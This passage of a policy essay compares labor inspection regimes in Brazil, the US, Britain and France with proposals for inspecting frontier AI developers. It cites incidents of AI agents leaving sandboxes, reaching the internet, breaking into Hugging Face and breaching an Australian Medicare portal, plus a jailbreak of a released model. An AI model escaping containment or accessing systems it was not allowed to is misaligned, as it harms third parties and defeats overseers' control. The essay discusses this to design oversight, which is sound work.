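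California's SB 53 grants part of this. It bars frontier developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

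But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chip scheduler and notices a training run missing from the register is probably not one of them, and neither is a contractor. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That helps little if the danger involves nothing illegal, which is quite likely when the law lets developers write most of their own safety rules.

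The EU's rules cover more people. Since August 2026 its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, and requires authorities to keep their identities confidential. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel that lets informants answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. But the directive mainly concerns breaches of EU law, and if an American company fired an engineer in San Francisco, a European court could do little to help.

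### The three researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The case is awkward because METR also works inside OpenAI by agreement, and the company had itself chosen to trust METR with some of its secrets.

A company in OpenAI's position can reasonably argue that its agreement with evaluators on what they may see won't work if each employee decides separately what else to share. Information about training methods could help a rival, and METR doesn't have an inspector's legal duty of secrecy. A developer that can't control what information gets out may also decide to give fewer evaluators access.

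The counterargument is that evaluators exist to learn things a company might prefer not to tell them. Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR will be careful about what they say to it, even in interviews the company has approved. That harms the evaluation whether or not the dismissals were fair. Their fairness depends largely on what the researchers shared. Sharing evidence of a danger that managers were ignoring would be much easier to justify than sharing an interesting training technique.

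Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive settles the matter, because both mainly protect reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, and a private evaluator is neither. The directive does allow an employer to have an outside organization run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could protect such conversations by appointing its evaluator to that role. A state inspectorate would not need this arrangement, because its inspectors could question the three researchers alone under Article 12, and the company would have little basis for treating their answers as a leak.

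Stronger protection would still leave informants worse off than if they had kept quiet. The US Securities and Exchange Commission addresses this by paying informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward could make up for the shares an informant loses at an AI company. But it would also attract weak claims, and it would not help informants who reveal dangers that are legal, because those lead to no fine.

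### Accident reports

Inspectorates rely on mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones. Article 14 of Convention No. 81 requires that inspectorates be notified of industrial accidents and occupational diseases, and leaves the details to national law. American employers have eight hours to report a death and 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an injury that puts a worker in hospital. Brazilian employers must report an accident by the next working day, and a death immediately. If the employer does not report it, the injured worker, the family, the union, the doctor or any public authority may do so instead.

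AI rules now set similar deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. An amputation is easy to recognize, but a critical safety incident under SB 53 is harder to identify. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report.

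In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would have helped little even if it had applied, because its reports go to an emergency office in California and it doesn't require anyone to warn a victim abroad.

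Lawmakers regulating AI could copy Brazil's rule on who may report, because others may learn of an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the break-in before OpenAI did. SB 53 already lets members of the public send reports to the emergency office. A stronger version would let victims, cloud providers and evaluators file a formal report that the developer would have to answer.

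Near misses need gentler treatment, since a company that expects punishment has an incentive to classify them as trivial. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. An AI inspectorate could likewise be more lenient with developers that report early and treat concealing an incident as a serious offense.

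Lawmakers would also have to decide when the reporting deadline starts to run. A deadline that runs from discovery favors a company that investigates slowly, so the law could start it at the first internal alarm. Counting from OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, in time for an inspector to ask why the test was still running. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, after the break-in. Starting at the first alarm would also produce many reports of false alarms, which inspectorate staff would have to read.

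## What can an inspector do about a violation?

Inspectors can respond to a violation with advice, a formal notice, a fine, an order to stop work, or a referral for prosecution. Under Article 17 of ILO Convention No. 81, employers who break the law are liable to "prompt legal proceedings without previous warning", but inspectors may warn or advise them instead. Article 13 lets inspectors order an employer to alter the plant by a deadline if they have reasonable cause to believe it threatens workers' health or safety. If the danger is imminent, they can order measures that take effect at once. Article 18 requires adequate penalties but does not set amounts.

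### What a violation costs in Brazil

Brazil gives its labor auditors less choice than the treaty does, since they generally have to write an infraction notice when they find a violation. The employer has ten days to present a defense, and then an official in the regional labor office, not the auditor, decides whether the notice stands and how much the employer owes. The employer then has ten more days to appeal to the ministry's inspection secretariat in Brasília, or can give up the appeal and pay half the fine. If the employer loses the appeal and still does not pay, the federal government's lawyers can collect the fine in court.

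The fines are small. The labor ministry's table of fines (MTE, 2025) lists R$3,058.28 for each employee whose work card (the official record of a job) the employer did not fill in on time, plus the same amount for each repeat violation. That is about two months' pay at the minimum wage. Congress set this fine at R$3,000 in 2022, and three years of adjustments had raised it by only 2%, much less than prices rose. Fines for safety violations depend partly on the number of employees, according to *Risco grave e iminente* (IBP, 2015), a briefing from the oil industry's institute.

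Like the Chilean fish sellers, an employer who cares only about money weighs the gain from breaking the law, *g*, against the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught, *p*, times the fine, *F*. To deter that employer, the fine has to be at least *g* ÷ *p*.

Take a Brazilian employer who hides one worker on the 2026 minimum wage of R$1,621 a month. The employer saves the 8% monthly payment into the worker's severance fund, or about R$1,556 a year. If auditors find the worker, the employer can face one fine for the work card and another for the missing registration, about R$6,000 in all. With a 2.9% yearly chance of an inspection, the expected penalty is

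0.029 × R$6,000 ≈ R$174

The fine would have to be about R$54,000, nine times higher, to cancel the saving. Auditors can also demand up to five years of unpaid severance contributions, which raises the expected cost to about R$400, still far below the saving. Including social security contributions and holiday pay, which the example omits, would make hiding the worker even more profitable.

Yet most private employees in Brazil do have registered jobs, so the formula must leave something out. Workers can sue in the labor courts, and many do after they leave. Employers who treat people badly are also more likely to be visited, because workers complain. An employer's guess about *p* may matter more than its true value, which would fit Lira and colleagues' finding that employers adjusted after a visit even without a penalty.

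### Do penalties make a difference?

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. In one of the better studies, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) found that injuries in Pennsylvania factories fell by 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but not after one without a penalty. The effect did not appear in factories with fewer than 20 or more than 250 workers.

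These comparisons probably overstate the effect of the fine itself. Inspectors fine employers whose workplaces have hazards, so workplaces that are inspected but not fined often have little to fix. The fines are also modest, with a federal maximum of $16,550 for a serious safety violation in 2025. The order to repair the hazard and the threat of a second visit, which come with a citation, may have more effect than the fine.

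Publicizing violations seems to be a cost-effective way to improve compliance. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties passed a cutoff, usually about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared workplaces near employers just above the cutoff with those near employers just below it. Where OSHA had issued a press release, other workplaces nearby improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. He thinks employers complied mainly to avoid trouble with their own workers.

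*Promoting Sustainable Compliance* (Pires 2008) compares what happened after Brazilian labor auditors handled similar problems in different ways. When auditors only punished, employers often paid the fines and continued the violations, and when auditors only taught, employers had little reason to change. Compliance lasted where auditors used the threat of punishment to get employers' attention and then helped them find a legal or technical solution they could afford. Pires studied a small number of selected cases, so he can explain how the combination works but not how often it does.

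Inspectors at an AI company would often know less than its engineers, so they could rarely teach the engineers how to fix a fault. But they would see inside a dozen developers. If one company had a good way to monitor its agents, the inspectors could describe the result they expected from the others without revealing the method. They would have to be careful, because even a hint might break the duty of secrecy.

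### Notices and fines for AI developers

For many violations, a notice with a deadline would be enough. If an inspector finds that a dozen people can copy the model weights but have no reason to, the company can revoke their access the same day. The inspector records the violation and checks the access list again on the next visit. A developer that repeats the violation should face a fine, since it can no longer claim that it made a mistake.

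New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, and at most 0.005% for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. California's SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

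Suppose this company expects a new model to bring in an extra $50 million a week, and gains $150 million by skipping a three-week safety test to release it sooner. If inspectors have an even chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $300 million to outweigh the gain. New York's maximum fine is 300 times too small. The EU's maximum is high enough, but regulators seldom impose the maximum, and at half of it the company would break even on average. Frequent visits and good registers would help by raising the chance of detection. At a 90% chance, the fine would need to exceed only about $167 million.

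No fine can deter a developer from a risk so large that the company would not survive to pay it. Managers can also treat a fine as their shareholders' problem, but they have to serve a prison sentence themselves. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former head of Massey Energy, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards at Upper Big Branch. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges, and he served the maximum sentence for the misdemeanor, one year in prison.

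Prosecutors might find it easier to prove that someone at an AI company lied than that someone took an unreasonable risk, because there is no agreement yet on what a reasonable precaution is. A backdated test report, for example, would be good evidence of a lie. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a ban on intentionally false statements about safety compliance, and fines that rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue.

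### Who can stop the work

A stop order is meant to prevent an accident, whereas a fine comes after the violation and sometimes after the accident. Brazilian auditors call an order that halts construction an *embargo* and one that shuts down a machine, an activity or a whole establishment an *interdição*.

Both depend on "grave and imminent risk". The 2019 regulation from SEPRT, the government secretariat then in charge of labor, defines this as any working condition that could cause an accident or illness with serious injury. Despite the word "imminent", the definition does not specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur. Auditors estimate how bad the injury could be and how probable it is, then compare that risk with the risk that would remain if the employer took the required precautions. If the gap is large enough, they can stop the work.

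Brazilians have argued over who holds this power. Article 161 of the labor code, as published by the auditors' union Sinait, gives it to the regional superintendent, a ministry manager, who must act on a technical report. *A incompatibilidade constitucional do artigo 161 da CLT* argues that a stop order has to take effect immediately, and treats the superintendent's role as an obstacle to that. Under the procedure in SEPRT (2019), which the ministry has since replaced, an auditor who found such a risk on site had to write the report urgently, and the order needed no other authority's approval. The employer has ten days to appeal and must keep paying the workers during the halt. Defying the order is a crime.

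In the United States, an inspector's power to stop dangerous work depends on the workplace. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger must tell the workers and the employer, then ask the Secretary of Labor to seek a court order. A judge can issue an order without hearing the employer first, but it lasts five days at most. Most employers remove the danger before the case reaches court. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, and the order stands until the danger is gone. The mine's operator can appeal only after the miners are out.

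Congress gave mine inspectors this power because methane can explode long before a judge can review a case. The inspectors also have instruments that measure the gas and a legal limit to compare the readings with.

Inspectors repeatedly issued withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch mine, but these did not prevent the explosion there. Each order closed part of the mine until the company fixed the fault, and then the miners went back in. The law also has a stricter regime for mines with a pattern of serious violations, but because of a computer error, MSHA had not warned the mine that it might qualify. Stop orders remove individual dangers, but an employer that keeps creating new ones needs to face growing penalties or a longer closure.

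Britain's 1974 safety act falls between the two American systems. An inspector can prohibit an activity that risks serious personal injury, even if the activity has not started and the danger is not imminent. The ban stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. The act also covers risks to the public, so an inspector might in theory use it against an AI developer in London, though a court would want better evidence of likely injury than anyone now has for most models.

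### Imminent danger in a training run

A training run usually harms nobody while the model is only learning to predict text. The danger comes when the model can act, through tools or an internet connection, or when people can use or steal it. "Imminent danger" therefore has to refer to something an inspector can observe, not just to a model being powerful.

Some conditions would be clear enough:

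- Agents have left their sandbox, and copies of them are still running.
- Someone outside the company is copying the weights.
- Staff are using a model that the company itself rates as dangerous while its monitors are off.
- Users can get past the safeguards on a released model and obtain help with a biological weapon.

After OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, an inspector could have ordered the company to pause the hacking test and cut the agents off from the shared software store until engineers had checked the sandboxes. The agents had not yet attacked anyone, but they had reached the internet before. Under Brazil's method, the inspector would have compared the risk that day with the risk if the sandbox were sealed, and the gap was plainly large. The case for the order is weaker under the standard for American mines, because nobody was likely to die.

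Stopping a training run is cheaper than it sounds. Engineers can resume from the latest saved copy of the model. If 50,000 chips cost $2.50 an hour each, a halt of 72 hours wastes

50,000 × $2.50 × 72 = $9 million

A 1% chance of a billion-dollar accident in those three days would justify the halt on cost alone. But the delay may cost the developer more than idle chips if a rival gets ahead, and an inspectorate that stopped every run on a 1% suspicion would soon stop most of the industry. Halting internal deployment would slow the company's engineers, who would have to go back to an older model, but it would not cut off outside customers.

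A wrong order against a model that the public already uses does much more harm than a wrong order to pause a test, because hospitals, banks and software companies lose a tool they depend on. But nobody can take back a model's weights after a developer publishes them, so a mistaken decision not to intervene before then is permanent. The evidence needed for an order should depend on what the order stops. A single inspector's reasonable suspicion could be enough to pause one test briefly, but withdrawing a popular model should require much stronger evidence.

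Someone has to make this judgment within hours. A resident inspector who already knew the company's systems could interpret an alarm and talk to the engineers faster than a visiting team. The government's own testers know the most about dangerous capabilities. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might therefore doubt that an order based on their advice was purely technical.

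### The releases that Washington held back

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without a law written for the purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of security review before release. The order described participation as voluntary.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. DW reported that the order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone.

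Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the flaw justified a shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and said he found no risk beyond those posed by other public models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

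The administration used a softer form of control over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI released the model in June only to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

By July the government was also approving the partners that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).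 Later that month the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

These holds show that a state with enough leverage can stop a release in hours, but they lack most of what makes a labor inspector's stop order fair. A Brazilian auditor has to describe the danger in writing, apply a published definition and tell the employer how to appeal. Anthropic could have gone to court but chose to negotiate, which was probably quicker. A judge would also have found it hard to tell whether the government had applied the same test to other developers.

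### Proposals for a legal power to block

A few days before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic had called for a law giving the government such a power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. He also asked for protection against political favoritism.

One option that Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers would let an agency fine a developer, bar its further releases until it corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To limit abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to sue instead of issuing orders itself, with short provisional orders available when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, and not on its own view of the risk. That would protect developers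 from a hostile minister, but officials could do little about a new danger that no evaluation had looked for.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting named senior officials immediately halt development, internal deployment or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also wants each developer to state in advance the conditions under which it would stop. An inspector could then enforce the company's own rule, which is much easier than proving a danger from scratch.

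OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes giving the government power to block a model's release. The federal testing center would have to evaluate the strongest models before release and could recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This plan avoids political control over releases but leaves nobody able to stop a developer that ignores a bad result. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could do so through an emergency suspension.

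| Arrangement | Who can order a halt | What they can halt | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian labor auditor, 2019 rules | The auditor, with a technical report | A machine, activity, building project or site | Review after the order |
| US workplace safety inspector | A judge, at the government's request | The dangerous work | Must approve first |
| US mine inspector | The inspector | Any affected part of the mine | Review after the order |
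| June 2026 order on Fable 5 | The Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic did not sue |
| Anthropic's main safeguard option | A court, at an agency's request | Releases, and in extreme cases models in use | Approves first, except in emergencies |
| ARI's proposal | Named senior officials | Development, internal use and release | Government must ask within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's proposal | Nobody | Nothing | None |

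None of the AI proposals gives the power to the inspector on site. Letting one inspector withdraw a model that millions of people use would be reckless, but the Hugging Face case required a much smaller step. Lawmakers could let an inspector pause a single test or cut one group of agents off from the internet for 24 hours, and leave anything longer or wider to senior officials and then a judge.

### How the dirty list works

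Brazil sanctions employers who keep workers in slavery-like conditions by naming them on a "dirty list", which the labor ministry created in November 2003 and updates twice a year. An employer is added after auditors find such conditions and it loses its defense at both administrative levels. The name stays on the list for two years. An employer can leave early by signing an agreement with the ministry to put things right, which moves it to a separate watch list (Junqueira 2026, *Governo de Rondônia e mais 81 entram para Lista Suja da escravidão*).

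The list itself carries no penalty, but banks and companies use it to judge risk, for example when deciding on a loan. Rules from Brazil's monetary council bar listed employers from subsidized rural credit, which many farms need to plant their next crop. Companies that signed a national pact in 2005 promised not to buy from listed employers. A rancher who could easily pay R$6,000 per worker may therefore lose much more if banks stop lending to him and slaughterhouses stop buying his cattle. Employers challenged the list in the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2020.

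The update of 6 October 2026 added 82 names, bringing the total to 508. Agriculture had the most new entries (17), followed by logging and charcoal (13). One of the new names was the state of Rondônia, where auditors and police had rescued two Venezuelan workers in September 2025. The workers were renovating an Indigenous school under a state contract. Even a state government can therefore be listed, provided the ministry publishes the names from its auditors' cases, which it has not always done.

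The Rondônia case took about 13 months from rescue to publication. That is reasonable for a punishment that can ruin a business, and employers get two chances to defend themselves. An AI developer might release two or three new models in that time.

### Would a register hurt an AI developer?

A slaughterhouse that drops one ranch can buy cattle from thousands of others, but a bank that dropped one of the three strongest AI developers would have only two left to choose from, and moving its software to a different model would take work. If inspectors found violations at all three, customers would have no supplier without violations to switch to, so publishing the violators' names would change very little.

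The closest thing to an official AI blacklist so far came when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk, after the company objected to some military uses of its models. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued and remained a leading developer. Because the designation punished a disagreement rather than a safety violation, it is little evidence of how customers would treat a company that inspectors had caught skipping tests. It does suggest that losing the government's business would not by itself bring down a large developer.

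Workers and investors may respond more strongly than customers do. The press releases Johnson studied worked mainly because employers feared their workers' reaction, and AI researchers can find a job at a rival far more easily than most factory workers can. Investors also matter to developers that want to sell shares to the public. Lawmakers could also attach consequences to being listed on a register, as Brazil has done with rural credit. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, and lawmakers could extend that rule to models whose developer has not fixed a violation.

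A register covering only a dozen companies should list each violation as well as the companies' names. Each entry could give the date, the model, the inspectors' finding, and how many days the company took to fix the violation. A buyer could then compare a developer that repaired three small faults within a week with one that left a serious fault open for four months. To avoid a 13-month wait, inspectors could publish a finding as soon as the first official upheld it, and mark it as under appeal. If the developer later won its appeal, it would have suffered some unfair publicity, so the inspectorate would need to correct the entry as prominently as it had published it.

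## Who can put pressure on the inspectors?

Companies and politicians have good reason to try to influence an inspector who can close a site or start the process for putting an employer on a public register. An inspectorate is captured when it comes to serve the companies it inspects or their political allies. This can happen without anyone committing a crime, and a captured inspector may sincerely believe that the company has done nothing wrong.

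### Money, careers, information and orders

The simplest form of capture is bribery, in which an inspector takes money to leave a violation out of the report. Brazil makes this harder by forbidding anyone to destroy an infraction notice once an auditor has written it, but an auditor could still take money not to write one. An AI inspector would also have information that is valuable outside the company. Someone who learned early that a developer had to postpone a model could profit by trading shares in the developer's suppliers.

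The hope of a better job can influence an inspector without anyone mentioning it. Suppose an inspector earns $500,000 a year and a developer would pay $1.5 million. If going easy on the developer raised the chance of an offer by ten percentage points, leniency would be worth about $100,000 on average for each year in the new job. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

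Ambition can also make officials stricter, because a tough record impresses employers. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found mostly this effect, but also signs of leniency where the defense firms already employed many former commission lawyers. The AI safety field is even more closely knit than the commission and those firms, so the finding of leniency probably applies to it more than the finding of strictness.

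Inspectors may also depend on a company for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not make clear to the agency how strongly new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Officials who need a company's engineers to explain a system tend to adopt those engineers' view of it.

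The inspectors' own government can also put pressure on them. A minister can overrule a finding, cut a budget, transfer an inspector or dismiss the head of the service. The minister may be doing a friend a favor, or may think the country needs the factory being inspected. Brazil's recent fight over its "dirty list" of employers caught using slave labor has been mainly about this kind of pressure.

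### What Article 6 protects

Article 6 of Convention No. 81 requires inspectors to be public officials with stable employment, "independent of changes of government and of improper external influences". An inspector with a permanent post has more to lose by taking a bribe, less need for a job at an inspected company, and less to fear from the next minister.

But Article 4 of the same treaty puts inspection under the supervision of a central authority. In Brazil that authority is the labor ministry, so the minister is not obviously an external influence. The treaty does not specify who makes the final decision in a case, or when a minister who reverses an inspector's decision is interfering rather than supervising.

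Brazil's 2002 inspection decree more explicitly forbids the ministry's leaders from interfering in inspection or harming the auditors' impartiality or authority, as partner organizations of CONATRAE, the national commission against slave labor, pointed out in 2025. But the decree ranks below the labor code, which is a statute and contains an article that favors the minister.

### The attempt to redefine slave labor

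In October 2017 the labor minister, Ronaldo Nogueira, issued an ordinance whose stated purpose was to regulate unemployment insurance for rescued workers. Jornal da Chapada's *Ministra do STF Rosa Weber suspende portaria sobre o trabalho escravo* (2017) reports that the ordinance would also classify exhausting hours as slavery-like only if the employer restricted the workers' freedom of movement, give auditors more paperwork, and require the minister's approval to publish the dirty list.

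Opponents argued before Brazil's supreme court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, that the approval rule put a "political filter" on a strictly technical question. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the ordinance about a week after its publication. According to CONATRAE, the court later objected that such a rule made an inspection's effect depend on one politician's will.

The new definition might have done more damage than the approval rule. Auditors would have kept all their powers of entry but found fewer violations, because less of what they saw would have been illegal. A government could weaken an AI inspectorate in the same way by raising the computing threshold at which the law applies or narrowing the definition of a reportable incident, and few voters would notice.

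Another 2017 ruling attracted less attention but mattered more later. That June, a labor court in Brasília ordered the government to publish the list with every employer that had lost its final administrative appeal since July 2014. Labor prosecutors had sued because the government was not doing so.

### The minister takes over the JBS case

In 2024 labor auditors rescued ten people who worked for a contractor that loaded and unloaded cargo for JBS Aves, the poultry business of the meatpacker JBS, in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. Claims Journal (2025) reports that they worked shifts of up to 16 hours, lived in lodgings without clean drinking water, and had unlawful wage deductions that made it harder to leave. The public defenders who later examined the case add that the workers ate chickens the company had rejected for sale.

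JBS Aves lost at both levels of the ministry's procedure and received the final decision on 6 August 2025. It then alleged irregularities and asked the labor minister, Luiz Marinho, to take over the case. The inspection secretariat answered that the dispute was closed. The company asked Marinho again, directly, and he requested the file. The secretariat sent a digital copy and kept the original.

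On 9 September the ministry's legal adviser supported the takeover in the Advocacia-Geral da União's *Despacho nº 02876/2025/CONJUR-MTE/CGU/AGU* (2025). He relied on Article 638 of the labor code, which lets the minister take over any inspection matter and decide it himself, while it is under way or within 90 days of the final ruling. He argued that a takeover is not an appeal, so the secretariat could not block one by declaring the appeals over. He told the secretariat to hand over the original file.

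The adviser accepted that there were "robust indications" that the company might belong on the list. He thought the minister should step in because of the company's size and economic importance. A listing could hurt its trade and its image, and perhaps the whole industry, with consequences abroad.

The federal public defenders replied on 25 September in the Defensoria Pública da União's *Nota Técnica DPU/GT-CEC Nº 4/2025* (2025). They argued that Convention No. 81 ranks above ordinary statutes in Brazil, so Article 638 cannot authorize what Article 6 of the treaty forbids. A 1999 law allows takeovers only in exceptional cases and with proper justification. A 2024 ordinance requires the ministry to list an employer once no appeal remains and gives the minister no discretion. The defenders pointed out that if size were a good reason, every large company could demand a review by the minister.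 Heineken and the builder MRV had gone on the list without such a review.

The defenders' point that Article 638 dates from 1943 is weaker, because much of the code that the auditors enforce dates from the same year. They also claimed that no minister had interfered to keep a company off the list in the list's 22 years. That may be true of individual companies, but in 2017 a court had to order the ministry to publish the list.

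Their argument about size is the strongest. Article 638 does seem to give the minister the power he used, and there is a case for a final check, because a listing can ruin a business and the officials who hear the appeals work for the same ministry as the auditors. But an employer who thinks those officials got it wrong can go to court, where the size of the company is not supposed to matter.

Marinho took over two more cases that autumn, according to a later statement by CONATRAE's partners. In the case of Santa Colomba, a farming company, his lawyers again cited economic importance. The other case concerned APAEB, a community association that produces and sells sisal, a plant fiber. Marinho annulled APAEB's infraction notices, removed it from the list and sent the file to the ministry's disciplinary office to look for faults in how officials had handled the case. He also ordered the ministry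 not to publish his decision.

The auditors then suspended new anti-slavery operations, though teams already on the road would finish their work. They said this was not a strike and set three conditions for resuming: an end to the effects of the takeovers, a guarantee against reprisals, and access to the secret files.

On 2 December 2025 a judge in Brasília, Katarina Roberta Mousinho de Matos, declared all three takeovers ineffective. Labor prosecutors had asked her to enforce the June 2017 judgment, which was final. She gave the government five days to put JBS Aves, Santa Colomba and APAEB on the list. She also barred it from using takeovers to get around the judgment and from keeping decisions about the list secret. The prosecutors only had to show that the companies had lost their final appeal and that the ministry had not listed them, not that Marinho had favored anyone.

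### BYD on the list for three days

In December 2024, Brazilian inspectors found 163 Chinese workers in slavery-like conditions at a factory construction site of the Chinese carmaker BYD in Camaçari, Bahia. BYD ended its contract with Jinjiang, the contractor that had brought them. Caixin Global's *Brazil court temporarily removes BYD from forced labor blacklist* (2026) reports that BYD also reached a settlement in December 2025, with compensation for the workers and R$40 million (about $8 million) in damages.

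President Lula had strongly supported the factory as part of his plans for industry and the environment, according to *BYD blacklisted in Brazil after 163 workers rescued from slave-like conditions* (bne IntelliNews, 2026). Even so, the ministry added BYD to the list on 7 April 2026. *Chinese carmaker BYD added to Brazil’s forced labor list* (Corrêa, 2026) reports that the ministry added 168 other employers at the same time.

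Reports collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) show that BYD was off the list again in under three days. A court had temporarily removed it on the ground that the workers were employees of the subcontractor. In July, Uzêda (2026) wrote in *Os detalhes não esclarecidos de como BYD escapou da lista suja* that BYD had escaped the list while Jinjiang was on it, and that another BYD partner, Engenova, had taken on Jinjiang's staff.

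The judge's reasoning may be wrong, since a company that controls a building site can usually find out how its contractors house people. But the company contested its listing the way it is supposed to, by arguing in court about who employed the workers, and the court made an order that the other side can challenge. An AI developer could similarly argue that a cloud provider or an outside testing firm ran the test that went wrong. AI laws should therefore state when a developer is responsible for its contractors.

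The government's reaction is harder to defend. By 13 April it had dismissed the head of labor inspection, and sources tied the dismissal to BYD's listing, according to press reports collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In June the ministry accused an official of disobedience after the official had contradicted the minister over the list (Jornal de Brasília's *Ministério acusa de desobediência servidor que contrariou ministro* (2026)).

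Courts can come under suspicion too. One listed case involves Sônia Maria de Jesus, a domestic worker whom auditors found in the home of an appeals judge in the state of Santa Catarina. In July 2026 the regional labor court there annulled the administrative case, which removed it from the list. In September the country's highest labor court suspended that ruling and put the case back (Barros 2026, *TST devolve caso de escravizada em casa de juiz à Lista Suja*). The annulment may have had good legal reasons, but it looks bad when a local court decides a case about a senior local judge, and a national court was better placed to settle it.

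### Where the interference came

Nobody seems to have told the auditors in Rio Grande do Sul or Bahia what to find. They entered the workplaces, interviewed workers and issued notices, and their findings were upheld on appeal within the ministry. In that sense, they had the independence that Article 6 gives inspectors. The interference came later, when the ministry had to decide whether to publish an employer's name.

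The effects still reached auditors in the field, who have less reason to take risks on a remote farm if they expect a minister to throw out their work or a disciplinary office to review it. Operations freed more than 2,000 people in 2024, so each month without new operations would leave roughly 170 people waiting longer to be freed.

Marinho once led a metalworkers' union, and Lula's government counts the fight against slave labor among its achievements. A government friendly to workers can still give in to pressure when a particular factory or exporter is at stake. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem under a government that cared about AI safety but also wanted its national champion to win.

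### An inspector in the dock

In a French case, an employer appears to have put pressure on an individual inspector. In 2013 a labor inspector in the Alps told Tefal, the cookware maker, that the working-hours agreement at its Rumilly factory broke the law. An anonymous employee later sent her internal company emails, which appeared to show that Tefal's managers had complained about her to her superior and discussed getting her moved. She passed the emails on to unions.

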